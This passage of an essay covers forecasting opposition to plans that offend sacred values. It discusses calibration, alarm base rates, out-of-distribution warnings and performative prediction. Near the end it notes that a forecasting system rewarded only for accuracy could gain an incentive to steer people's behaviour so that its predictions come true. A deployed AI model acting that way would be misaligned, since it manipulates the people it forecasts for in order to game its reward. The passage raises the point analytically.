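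It is also much easier to notice that a plan touches a moral commitment than to estimate how many people will act on it. A third of Ukrainians said they would take up arms against an invasion, which correctly suggested that there would be resistance but was a poor estimate of its size. A planner who uses a probability threshold to decide needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that opponents block about 10% of the plans given a 10% chance of being blocked. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and few forecasters have made that many about plans without precedent.

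High stakes can make calibration less important, though. If being blocked would mean a loss of 1,000, the government should reject the plan whether the chance is 10% or 60%, so noticing that the plan would flood a cemetery may be enough. If the loss would be only 50, the government should adopt the plan at 10% and reject it at 60%.

Almost every plan offends somebody's values, so it is easy to raise too many alarms. Suppose opponents would block 4 of 100 costly reforms, and an analyst raises an alarm about 20 reforms that include those 4. Each alarm then has a 20% chance of being right, and the government should heed it. If the analyst raises alarms about 90 reforms, including the same 4, the chance is only 4.4%, and the government would do better to ignore them. Meehl said of an expert who notices something unusual that "we can check up on him actuarially", by counting how often such hunches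 are right. Planners could check alarms about sacred values in the same way if they kept records of them.

### Knowing when a forecast is unreliable

A forecaster using a behaviour-only model can check whether a new case resembles the data. If every past offer of compensation was between $10,000 and $50,000, an offer of $100,000 should trigger a warning. The forecaster has to add this check separately, but that is easy to do. Without it, a neural network may give a confident answer about a case unlike any it has seen.

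Some evidence suggests that unfamiliarity is a good warning sign of forecast error. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and video games, plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and its own moves, not what the next position will look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that suits the task. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on three simple control tasks and games. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards. MuZero normally favours moves it has learned to prefer, which keeps its planning close to the sequences its model predicts more accurately. When the researchers removed this preference, planning failed completely in two of the three tests.

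A similar check on past cases of resistance would miss anything the forecaster didn't record. For example, a village with a sacred spring would look like any other if the records didn't mention springs. The check would also miss a change in how people respond, because the situation itself would still look familiar.

A value model can include the same check, but its most dangerous errors may come from its assumptions. The logit model would assign a high probability to a family accepting a large enough offer, even if the family holds a grave sacred. Similarly, the model that assumed Alice was fully rational assigned a high probability to the task not mattering to her.

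One remedy is to build several value models with different assumptions and compare their forecasts. In the invented land example, a model without absolutists forecasts 20% opposition at $100,000, and one in which half the owners are absolutists forecasts 55%. The planner can then see that the forecast depends on the share of absolutists, which nobody has measured. This won't help if all the models contain the same mistake.

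### When people know how the planner predicts them

Lucas's critique was that people adapt to a policy, but they can also adapt to a forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecast can still come true after people react to it.

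Suppose 60% of villagers would march if they heard no forecast, but each percentage point of turnout the authority predicts lowers that share by half a point, because people think they aren't needed. If the authority publishes a forecast of 60%, only 30% will march. If it publishes 40%, then 60 − 20 = 40% will march, and the forecast will be correct.

Perdomo shows that forecasters can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing in advance how people will react, but that the forecasts may be useless. In one example, announcing a chance of 50% or less makes the true chance one percentage point higher than announced, and announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, but no more informative than a coin toss. A forecaster who always announced 0% would be off by only one point, because the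 announcement would make the event rare. So a system rewarded only for accuracy could have an incentive to influence people's behaviour instead of predicting it.

People can become more predictable when they think someone has predicted them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let people take either Boxes A and B or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if "an AI system" had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the first experiment, 41% still took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what Box B held.

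No AI made the predictions. In a later experiment, the supposed AI's prediction for each person was the same all five times, and the predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came mainly from people who were always predicted to choose both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they may have learned to stop choosing it alone.

Opponents of a plan have a motive to make the forecast wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who change their finances to improve a credit score, until the score no longer predicts who will repay. If villagers learned that an authority moves graves wherever nobody has petitioned, they would start petitioning early, and petitions would no longer predict later resistance as they had before.

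Forecasts based on people's stated values have the same problem. Suppose 10 villages out of 100 call a site sacred, and 9 of them would resist its removal. If the authority begins to spare any site that people call sacred, 40 villages might say so. If only the same 9 would resist, the share of villages making the claim that would resist falls from 90% to about 22%. A planner could keep the method secret, but people can often guess it from the decisions. Publishing a forecast can also cause harm. One forecaster quoted in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recommends working out beforehand what could go wrong, especially in areas affected by conflict.
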